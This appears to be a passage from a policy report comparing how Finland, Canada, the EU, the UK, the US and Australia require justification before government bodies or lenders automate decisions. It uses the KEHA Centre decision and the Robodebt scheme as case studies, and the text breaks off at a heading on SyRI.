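Under section 53f, the person affected must be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to correct any part of the decision. Section 53e doesn't allow software to decide that request. The authority doesn't have to offer this route if the system grants what someone asked for and nobody else is involved. *Laki verotusmenettelystä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Finlex, 2023) makes a further exception for tax, allowing the tax authority to automate its response to some requests for correction, for example when a taxpayer sends new evidence and the authority accepts the request.

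Section 53g requires the authority to tell people that it decided their case automatically and where they can find the deployment decision.

### What goes into a deployment decision

Chapter 6a sets out the authority's main duties in five sections:

| Section | What the authority must do |
| --- | --- |
| 28a | Record who is responsible for what, and document the processing rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful, including how they avoid discrimination, establish the facts and give reasons |
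| 28b | Check before launch that the system matches this documentation, and name someone responsible for quality assurance |
| 28c | Monitor the automated decisions, correct errors without delay, and name someone responsible for this |
| 28d | Issue a deployment decision before launch |
| 28e | Publish the deployment decision on its website and tell the public how it uses automation |

The deployment decision must contain at least the authority's reasons, a list of the documents they are based on, the planned launch date, the date of the decision, the name of whoever made it, and a contact point. The authority must issue a new decision if a later change requires it to reassess whether it meets the conditions. The Legal Register Centre, a Finnish authority, says in *Automated decision-making* that it makes a separate decision for each type of matter it automates. The rules also cover private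 bodies that perform public administrative tasks. The pension insurer Varma, for example, commits on its *Automated decision-making* page to publishing its decisions to adopt automated systems.

These rules make it much easier to find out who was responsible. For at least five years after deciding a case, the authority must be able to show which processing rules it used and where a person took part. Employees who do this work face the same criminal liability as officials, except for removal from office.

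But under section 28d, the authority has to explain only why it is allowed to automate, not why it should. Its reasons must show which conditions for deployment apply and which legal provisions it relied on.

### A decision about jobseekers

The KEHA Centre, a state agency that runs information systems for Finland's employment services, issued a deployment decision on 14 October 2024. The decision, published as *Automated decision-making* (KEHA Centre, 2024), lets software issue employment statements when someone starts or ends a job search. Kela or an unemployment insurance fund then uses the statement to decide on the person's unemployment benefit.

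Most of the text is an argument that this is lawful, covering how the centre complies with each of the provisions described above and with the EU's data protection law. The software uses only fixed rules and no machine learning. If part of a case needs case-by-case consideration, an official handles that part. A case may also go to an official when what a jobseeker declared doesn't match other records.

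The centre says that some statements follow unambiguously from the law and the facts. For others, it relies on a passage in the government's bill that also permits automation where the law is open to interpretation but an authority has a well-established practice of deciding that type of case the same way. The deployment decision doesn't identify those types of case or give evidence that the practice is sound. Without that evidence, the centre may be automating past mistakes. If officials had always been too strict with a certain kind of jobseeker, the software would apply the same strictness to every jobseeker of that kind.

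The centre also says it tested the procedure thoroughly and named the people responsible for it. It gives no test results, so a reader can't tell how many cases it tried or how many the software got wrong. The English text also omits the planned launch date and contact point that section 28d requires.

The decision doesn't include the centre's reasons for automating. It has no estimate of the time or money saved, no comparison with the mistakes that staff make, and no mention of alternatives such as hiring more staff or simplifying the form. A jobseeker couldn't tell from it whether the aim was to pay people sooner or to employ fewer officials. These omissions are legal because section 28d doesn't require this information.

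There is a reasonable defence of leaving these things out. Parliament has already decided that authorities may automate routine decisions, and where the law determines the answer, an official and a program should reach the same one. That leaves mostly speed, cost and mistakes to compare, but mistakes can be serious even in a simple system. Suppose officials get 2% of statements wrong for various reasons, and the software gets 3% wrong because a programmer misread the rule on part-time work. The software's mistake would be easier to find and fix because it would be the same every time. Until someone found it, though, more jobseekers would get a wrong statement than before, all of them part-time workers.

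Nobody can appeal against the deployment decision. A jobseeker can't appeal against an employment statement either, but she can ask the employment authority to reconsider it. She can also challenge the benefit decision that relies on it, if necessary before the Unemployment Security Appeals Board and then the Insurance Court. These routes can correct her own case, but they don't let her argue that the centre should have left the statements to officials.

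She could complain to a supervisory authority. The Administrative Procedure Act lets anyone do so, but the complaint must concern an unlawful act or a failure to fulfil an obligation (Finlex, 2003, English version). If the centre had automated lawfully but for a bad reason, her complaint would probably fail.

### When an official signs the draft

The Finnish rules don't apply if a person makes the final decision. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office says when its system drafts a decision and an officer checks and finalises it, this isn't automated decision-making under the Act. Government slides on Hankeikkuna (2023), the state's project website, say the same about automation that assists officials.

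An authority can therefore avoid issuing a deployment decision by having an official approve every result. That approval is little protection if the official only glances at each file, as with the hiring manager and her red-rated candidates. The exclusion of machine learning doesn't cover drafts either, so an authority could have a learned model recommend refusals without issuing a deployment decision. EU data protection law might still treat those recommendations as automated decisions if officials draw strongly on them, as the lenders did with SCHUFA's scores.

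### The reasons a Canadian department must give

Canada's rules do cover systems that only advise. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, applies to technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The directive is an internal rule for federal departments, not an act of parliament. Before a system goes into production, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long online questionnaire.

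Section 2 of the questionnaire is headed "Reasons for automation". The government added questions on this subject in 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The wording from spring 2025, in the secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), requires the department to cover:

- its motive, with options that include clearing a backlog, making better decisions, lowering costs and using "innovative approaches"
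- which needs of its clients the system will address, and how it identified them
- the benefits it expects, and any trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives
- its current performance against its targets, and how it expects the system to change that
- whether it considered alternatives without automation and, if so, why it preferred automation
- what would happen if it didn't deploy the system

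The questions about performance are the most useful. Suppose a department takes 60 days to decide a claim, has a target of 30, and expects the system to reduce the time to 25. The directive also requires the department to publish information on how effective and efficient the system is in practice. If claims still take 55 days two years later, a journalist or a member of parliament can compare that with the 25 days the department expected. The KEHA Centre's decision contains nothing that anyone could check against later results in this way.

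The questions about alternatives are weaker. A department can answer that it considered none, and the form then has no follow-up question, so that department has less to explain than one that considered some. The questions also cover only non-automated alternatives, so a department that bought a complicated model could answer them truthfully without ever comparing the model with a simple formula in a spreadsheet.

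The question about not deploying the system offers five standard answers: the department couldn't provide the service, or the service would be late, too expensive, lower in quality or short of its targets. A department that would manage well without the system has to choose "Other" and say so in its own words. Few departments are likely to do that in a document meant to support their own project.

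### How 95 points can become Level II

The questionnaire produces a score, which places the system in one of four impact levels. The secretariat explains the calculation in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which it last updated in May 2026. There are now 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the measures a department takes to manage the risks. An earlier version by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 and 34. The risk questions carry up to 169 points:

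| Risk area | Maximum points |
| --- | --- |
| Project, including the reasons for automation | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Decision | 8 |
| Impact | 52 |
| Data | 55 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. A department may deduct 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of those points. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

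For example, a system with 95 risk points belongs in Level III because 95 is 56% of 169. The department needs 61.6 mitigation points for the deduction, so 61 points leave the system in Level III. With 62 points, the risk score falls to 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, which is 48% of 169, and the system drops to Level II.

Under the directive's 2023 text, a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Before a system operates, the deputy head, who is the department's most senior official, must approve it at Level III, and the Treasury Board must approve it at Level IV. At Level II, the system may decide without direct human involvement, and the directive doesn't require special approval. So a department could earn the single mitigation point that moves it from Level III to Level II by, say, improving its records of changes to the system, and no longer need a person to make the decision. Rewarding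 departments for safeguards is sensible, but good records don't replace a person who can reject the system's decision.

Not knowing an answer can also lower the score, because the secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the fewest points when they don't know. This rule is strict for mitigation questions, where a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about, but lenient for risk questions. A department that doesn't know how long the harm from a wrong decision might last would score lower than one that knows it could last for years. Some questions offer "Unsure" as an answer and ask for an explanation, which is better.

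The secretariat publishes the maximum score for each area but not the points for each answer, so readers can't tell from its explanation whether a weak reason for automating raises the score. The reasons can have only a small effect on the score, because they share 22 points, 13% of the total, with questions on other subjects such as public scrutiny and legal authority. The form calculates the score automatically, so the written explanations presumably don't affect it.

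The directive doesn't prohibit a system at any score. Even if every bad reason added points, they would only move the system to a higher level with more safeguards. At the higher levels, the deputy head or the Treasury Board has to approve the system and could refuse, but the directive doesn't tell them to refuse if the department considered no alternatives.

### Who checks a department's answers?

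The department fills in the questionnaire about its own project at the start of the design phase, when many of the answers about safeguards are promises. It fills it in again before launch, when it should describe what it built, and publishes this second version.

From Level II upwards, outside experts must review the system. The secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one expert at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV, who write independent reports. Reviewers need about five years of relevant experience, or a suitable mix of education and experience. They first check the department's answers against the evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch.

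The review could catch a department that claimed its 62nd mitigation point too easily. But the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends experts from outside the department. The final report goes "for consideration" to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, who is normally also responsible for completing the assessment. If the reviewers find a major problem, the department may reject their recommendation as long as it explains why.

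The guide's list of topics for reviewers includes data quality, fairness, privacy, security and staff training, but not whether the department should automate at all. A determined reviewer could still raise this, since the guide suggests that departments supply their reasons for automation, and reviewers are supposed to check the quality of the answers. If a department says it considered no alternatives, a reviewer could at least ask why.

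The directive doesn't require peer review by an outside expert for systems at Level I. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a system for managing a workload of claims. The system has 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, which puts it in Level I. That may well be the right level, but the department scored the system itself, and that score exempts it from the review that would have checked the score.

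There is little evidence on how carefully departments answer the questions. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials who run the assessment call it a work in progress. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's account of the same research, an immigration lawyer uses published assessments to understand the systems that affect his clients. This helps him, since he might not otherwise know a system was involved. But interviews with the officials in charge and one lawyer can't show whether the typical assessment is accurate.

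The government has also published an early version of a register of its AI systems. The assessments weren't enough to compile it, so the government also used access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. The published assessments therefore give an incomplete picture of the government's AI. This doesn't prove that departments are ignoring the directive, because the register covers AI in general and the directive covers only systems that help make decisions about clients.

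The secretariat has some power to press departments for better answers. It oversees compliance, and under the 2023 text the Treasury Board could respond to a breach with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen the accountability of senior officials. A November 2024 draft of those amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have required a senior official to send the secretariat a summary before launch, explaining how the use of the system is fair, effective and transparent. The draft also left out the section on consequences. If departments had to submit reasons but faced no consequences for bad ones, they would be providing information more than being held accountable for a decision.

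### The same plan in both countries

Imagine an agency that wants help with deciding claims for a housing benefit. What it has to justify depends on the country and on how it sets up the system. The Canadian column uses the directive's 2023 text for the role of human decision-makers:

| The agency's plan | In Finland | In Canada |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software applies fixed rules and nobody reviews the result | Lawful if no case-by-case consideration remains, after a deployment decision | Possible at Levels I and II, after a published assessment |
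| A learned model decides and nobody reviews the result | Not permitted under the general rules | Possible at Levels I and II, after a published assessment |
| A learned model recommends and an official decides | No deployment decision needed | Possible at any level, after a published assessment and any approval required |

Finland's approach is safer for the second plan, because a department under pressure might argue its way past a questionnaire but not a prohibition. But the prohibition could also rule out a model that would treat claimants better than the current staff do. Canada's approach is clearly better for the third plan, because a Finnish agency could let a model steer thousands of refusals without publishing any reasons for using it.

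Neither Finland nor Canada requires an agency to say, before it launches a system, how bad the results would have to be for the agency to switch it off. Finnish authorities must correct errors that could affect their decisions, and Canadian departments must monitor their systems' results.

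## What do the EU, the UK, the US and Australia ask before deployment?

The Finnish and Canadian rules cover public administration, so they don't apply to a bank that lets a model refuse loans. Data protection law in the EU and the UK does apply to such a bank. The main American and Australian rules, like Canada's, bind government agencies.

Four questions make these regimes easier to compare: whether the delegator must say why it is delegating, whether it must consider alternatives, who sees its answers, and whether anyone can refuse the delegation.

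### The EU's ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice read this as a ban, so it protects people even if they never invoke it. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

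A bank has to justify automating a decision only as far as the exception it relies on requires. If it relies on the contract exception, it must show that automation is necessary for the contract. Under guidelines that European data protection regulators endorsed in 2018, automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. In the guidelines' example, an employer with tens of thousands of job applications may have no practical way to draw up a shortlist without first sifting them automatically. A bank with 50 loan applications a week would find it much harder to argue that it needs automation. But it could ask applicants for explicit consent instead, and then it wouldn't have to show that the contract required automation.

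In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, wrote that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. This slightly overstates the change, because the proposal kept the list of exceptions. But the proposal would have removed the closest thing in Article 22 to a question about alternatives.

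The member states seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. Their first compromise text appeared to drop them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU announced the member states' final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament still had to agree on its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing article applies until the member states and Parliament adopt a new one.

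The ban's main weakness is the word "solely". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) points out that many risks of discrimination are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated. The SCHUFA judgment narrowed this gap, but a bank can still fall outside Article 22 if its loan officers really do depart from the score, however weak its reasons were for buying the score.

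### Necessary for what?

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people. This includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that is used to make significant decisions about them. The decisions don't have to be solely automated, so a bank can't avoid the assessment by having a loan officer make the final decision.

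The bank must describe the processing and its purposes, assess the risks and set out its safeguards. It must also assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate for those purposes. This assessment is more or less demanding depending on how the bank words the purpose. If the purpose is "to assess loan applications automatically", automation is necessary by definition. If it is "to lend to people who can repay", the bank should have to consider whether loan officers or a simple affordability rule would do as well with less data. A regulator could reject the first wording as circular, but Article 35 contains no rule for choosing between them.

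The test also concerns the use of personal data, which is only part of the decision to delegate. A model that uses three facts about each applicant intrudes less than one that uses 300, so it might pass more easily even if it predicts repayment badly. Other parts of the GDPR require accuracy and fairness, but Article 35 does not require the comparison of costs and results that the city needed for its home visits.

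The bank doesn't have to publish the assessment. It must consult the data protection authority only if the assessment finds a high risk that the bank can't reduce enough. The authority then normally has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and it can prohibit the processing. As with Canada's Level I systems, the delegator's own judgment therefore determines whether an outsider reviews the project before launch. The authority can still demand the assessment later, for instance after a complaint.

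### What Article 27 of the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Most private employers aren't covered either, although the Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk.

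The assessment has six parts, which a bank might complete like this:

| What Article 27 requires | What the bank might write |
| --- | --- |
| The process in which it will use the system | The model scores loan applications and rejects those below a cutoff |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Every working day for three years |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Loan applicants, including young people and recent migrants |
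| The specific risks of harm to them | The model may wrongly reject people with short credit histories |
| How human oversight will work | A loan officer reviews a rejection if the applicant asks |
| What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | A complaints team investigates, and the risk committee gets a monthly report |

The bank could answer all six items honestly and completely without revealing why it wants the model. The article doesn't require it to say what benefit it expects, whether its loan officers make fewer mistakes than the model, or whether it considered hiring more of them. The "intended purpose" in the first item means, under the Act, the use that the provider intended, so the bank has to fit its process to the vendor's purpose but doesn't have to defend its own.

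The last row comes closest to requiring a stop condition. A bank could write that it will suspend the model if wrongful rejections exceed 5%, but a complaints procedure also satisfies the wording. Article 26 separately requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but it leaves the bank to judge, after launch, when the risk is serious enough.

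Two further rules make the assessment easier to complete. In similar cases, the bank may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider carried out. This avoids repetition, but the provider can't know how busy a particular bank's loan officers are. Since the 2026 amendments, the bank may also copy in or refer to relevant parts of its GDPR assessment. That could bring the discussion of necessity into the same document, but Article 27 doesn't require the bank to include it.

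The bank must send its results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. Public authorities must also put a summary of their findings in an EU database, most of which is open to the public, so a welfare claimant may be able to see more than a loan applicant. The amended Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. These bodies can ask questions and act on what they find, so the assessment has a forum. However, the documentation may not contain the delegator's reasons.

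*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum standard, so national authorities can scrutinise public-sector deployments more strictly. On that reading, a member state could require its agencies to explain why they chose AI over more staff. FRA, the EU's rights agency, wants clear and consistent guidance on the assessments. Guidance could encourage deployers to discuss alternatives, but it couldn't add a seventh required item to the list in Article 27.

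### When the AI Act's duties begin

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the proposal to amend the GDPR. Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is its official record, dated 24 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text, which sets these dates:

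- **2 December 2027:** the duties begin for high-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. Article 27 belongs to this group.
- **2 August 2028:** they begin for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Article 27 doesn't cover these systems.
- **2 August 2030:** providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if the systems were in use before the duties began.

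A private bank gets a more generous rule for old systems. If its credit model goes into service in November 2027, the bank does not have to complete an assessment under Article 27 unless the model's design later changes significantly. A bank that starts using its model a month later must complete one first. This spares companies from reopening finished projects, but it also gives them a reason to rush models into service, and people rejected by an older model are affected just as much. Finland was stricter about automated systems its authorities already had.

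### The UK reverses the default

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. A UK organisation may now make most significant decisions by solely automated means if it provides safeguards. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the regulator sees the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

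The organisation must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards help someone whose loan application a bank has refused, but they don't require the bank to explain why it stopped having loan officers decide.

A stricter rule remains for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. A life insurer that wants to automate decisions using medical records needs explicit consent to the use of all the personal data involved. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and using the data must also serve a substantial public interest.

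The reversal may change little for an ordinary loan, because a bank in the EU can often use the contract or consent exception. It matters more where there is no contract, such as when a council wants software to decide who joins its housing waiting list. An EU council would normally need a law that authorises automated decisions and protects those affected, because people who need a home can rarely consent freely. A British council must still act within its powers, but Article 22 no longer requires a law that authorises the automation itself, so the legislature has less say in whether to delegate.

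One argument for the British approach is that a ban encourages the token human approval that Green criticises. An organisation that may lawfully automate a decision has less reason to pretend that a person is making it, though some temptation remains because the safeguards cost money.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers may make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful in particular cases. They could specify, for example, that glancing at a score before clicking "reject" doesn't count. Such regulations would settle many arguments about whether an organisation has delegated a decision, but they wouldn't settle whether it should have delegated it.

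UK organisations must still carry out impact assessments for high-risk processing, including the test of necessity and proportionality. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, a law firm's guide, recommends adding the new criteria to assessments of automated decisions. The UK has therefore kept the main question about a delegator's reasons, with the same weaknesses as in the EU. Central government also has a transparency standard, whose template includes a tool's benefits, the previous process and the alternatives considered. The standard provides for publishing records but doesn't give outsiders a veto.

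Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that a lender could be discriminating unlawfully under equality law if it shows staff a model's prediction only when the model is fairly certain. Models tend to be less certain about groups with little data, so applicants from these groups would more often have to wait for an unaided loan officer and depend on that officer's judgement. Sargeant and colleagues think it is legally safer to show every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, but they say it is unclear whether this would improve decisions.

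If a lender's use of an AI system puts a protected group at a disadvantage, the lender may have to show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This involves explaining its reasons and why it did not choose an alternative, and a court can reject that explanation. The test would not apply to a model that treats every group equally badly. It also applies only once somebody identifies the disadvantage and brings a claim, usually after the lender has been using the system for some time.

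### What American agencies must document

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers most federal agencies but not companies, state governments or national security systems. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, so these rules cover some AI advice that the Finnish rules do not.

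Before deploying such a system, an agency must complete an impact assessment that covers:

- the intended purpose and expected benefit
- the quality and suitability of the data and the model
- the potential effects on people, including on their privacy and civil rights
- when and how the agency will reassess the system
- the costs
- the results of an independent review within the agency
- an official's acceptance of the remaining risk

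The first item requires the agency to give real reasons, because it must support the benefit it claims with metrics or, failing that, qualitative analysis. As in Canada, people can later compare the forecast made before launch with the results. The cost item gives the agency half of what it needs to work out how many extra caseworkers it could hire for the same money. But the list has no separate item for alternatives, so the agency could describe the model's costs and benefits thoroughly without doing that calculation.

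The last two items identify people who can be questioned. The reviewer must not have worked directly on developing the system, and the official who accepts the risk can't easily blame the vendor later. But both belong to the agency that wants to deploy the system, unlike Canada's outside reviewers.

The memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put its minimum practices in place for high-impact AI. Besides the assessment, these include testing before launch, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that can't comply must safely stop using the system. That requirement is stronger than anything in Canada's questionnaire, but it depends on whether the agency followed the practices, so an agency that properly documents a weak benefit has still complied.

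An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The first ground makes sense for a tool that warns of an approaching storm, where a delay for paperwork could lead to deaths. The second is easier to apply too broadly, since an agency that has already moved its staff to other work may find almost any pause unacceptable. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt, which creates a risk that they keep running past their time limit.

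The agency must report each waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. It also publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses. The public can therefore learn that a system exists and, if the agency waived a safeguard, why. The memorandum doesn't require the agency to publish the impact assessment, so the agency's reasons for delegating may be visible only to the agency and the budget office.

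### Australia's question about non-AI alternatives

Australia's federal government asks about alternatives more directly. Its Digital Transformation Agency provides an AI impact assessment tool, a form on which agencies describe the problem they want to solve, how AI would help and what benefits they expect. They must also outline non-AI alternatives.

Starting with the problem is sensible because it helps an agency think of alternatives. If the problem is that people wait 40 minutes on the phone, the agency can consider more staff, a clearer letter or a call-back service, which are harder to think of if it starts with "we want a chatbot". As in Canada, though, an agency can fill in the field with an alternative nobody would choose, such as hiring 500 people for a small office. The answer is useful only if someone asks for the costs and expected results of a realistic alternative.

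The tool's guidance on *Accountability* also covers authority. Agencies should consider whether the system fits the scope of the decision-maker's discretion and the law that gives that person the power to decide. They should also consider whether the design ensures that the decision-maker takes account of everything the law requires, whether that person can override the system, and how to review and test any change in the system's use. An agency that followed this advice would probably notice if its system was about to make a decision that nobody had the power to make. But the guidance uses the word "consider" throughout, and each agency judges whether its own answers are good enough.

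In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt, Australia's unlawful debt scheme, recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Agencies would have to explain their automated processes in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended that the government consider setting up a body to monitor and audit automated decision-making.

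Australia's Parliament amended the Privacy Act in 2024 to require disclosure of certain automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, agencies and businesses covered by the Act must list in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information their programs use and the kinds of decisions involved. The requirement applies to decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests, including decisions made by a person when a program does something "substantially and directly related" to them.

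The amendment therefore covers both advice and full automation, and it applies to both banks and agencies. But it requires only a description, so an organisation could accurately state that a program uses income records to calculate debts without saying why it chose that method or whether the law allows it.

### The four answers

Only the first three rows include banks and other companies, because the American and Australian rows cover federal agencies. In most of these cases, privacy regulators and courts can also stop unlawful uses after launch.

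| | Must the delegator say why? | Must it consider alternatives? | Who sees the answer? | Can anyone refuse before launch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU: GDPR | It must state a purpose and, for solely automated decisions, fit an exception | Partly, through the tests of necessity | The regulator, if consulted or if it asks | The regulator, though few cases need to reach it |
| EU: Article 27 of the AI Act, from December 2027 | No | No | The market surveillance authority, and the public in summary for public authorities | No approval needed |
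| UK: data protection law | It must state a purpose, but needs an exception only for some sensitive data | Partly, through the test of necessity | The regulator, if consulted or if it asks | The regulator, though few cases need to reach it |
| US: M-25-21 | Yes, with evidence of the expected benefit | Not as a separate item | The agency and the budget office | The agency's own officials |
| Australia: impact assessment tool | Yes | Yes, non-AI alternatives | Mainly the agency | The agency's own officials |

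## What do the welfare cases show about deciding to automate?

Australia's questions about purpose and alternatives work only if officials answer them honestly. In 2015, officials preparing the Robodebt scheme wrote in their proposal to Cabinet that the scheme needed no new legislation, although government lawyers had already warned that its method might not be consistent with the law.

### How averaging created debts

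Robodebt's central step was an arithmetic division, which the royal commission describes in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The system did not use machine learning.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office knew only what an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a whole year. If that figure didn't match what a benefit recipient had declared, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, told her to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the program spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated the result as her income for each fortnight.

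Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly declaring that she earns nothing. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, which averages $500 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight (an invented rule, to keep the numbers simple), the program concludes that she was overpaid in all 13 fortnights:

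13 × 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $2,600

The department usually added a 10% penalty, bringing her debt to $2,860. She actually owes nothing.

She could end up with the same debt by answering truthfully. The department asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned, and did not warn them that the program would then average that amount.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, points out on Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings are unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours, and particularly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

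Before Robodebt, the department used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Its staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year and contacted employers when they couldn't resolve a discrepancy. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly without staff. Recipients had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

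### The warning that disappeared

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with the law, which required officials to consider what people actually earned each fortnight. Its policy staff gave a similar warning.

In February 2015 the Department of Human Services included this warning in a briefing to ministers. Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to policy and legislation. By 3 March officials had drafted a version for Cabinet that didn't mention averaging. They wrote that the proposal required no legislation and would not change how officials assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March as part of one of 51 budget proposals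 from the social services portfolio.

The decision was made at a clear point in time, by people who had been given false information about the most important fact. The royal commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the proposal no longer relied on averaging, because the number of reviews and the expected savings had hardly changed.

If the committee had insisted on seeing the legal advice, it would have learned that the scheme probably needed a retrospective change to people's entitlements, which Parliament might well have refused. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation accompany it to Cabinet, along with a statement of whether the government's own solicitor has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. This is better than adding another checkbox, because ministers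 can compare the claim about legislation with the advice itself.

A demand for evidence would also have exposed practical problems. In pilots during 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. At the pilot response rate, about 12,000 people a week would not reply and could have their income averaged. The department launched the full online system without properly evaluating the pilots. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

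The savings forecast was also doubtful. Officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies were all debts, although a discrepancy isn't necessarily an overpayment. Staff had also probably already recovered most of the money from those years by reviewing the worst cases. The government expected the whole package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years. It eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion.

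### Eleven years to find out who was responsible

Several forums could have stopped Robodebt earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and asked whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its lawyers, which supported averaging as a last resort but cited no legislation or case law. It sent the Ombudsman that opinion but not the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials provided it along with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman decided not to raise the legal question in his report, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

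Some recipients won cases at a tribunal, which ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's debts but kept averaging for everyone else. It could do this quietly because the tribunal didn't publish these decisions. As with the rejected job candidate, winning an appeal about one result didn't oblige anyone to reconsider the decision to delegate. The government abandoned averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019. A court challenge had led it to ask the Solicitor-General, who advised that the method could not establish a debt without further evidence.

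The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The agency cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence, and key admissions they made to its investigators can't be used in a criminal trial.

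These findings concern deception. An official can approve a badly justified scheme without being corrupt, so clearing someone of corruption doesn't mean they had good reasons for approving it. The royal commission had found that Morrison did nothing to ensure the departments developed the legislative changes he had agreed to. This criticism of how he handled the decision would still matter if he had acted entirely honestly.

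### Why secrecy counted against SyRI

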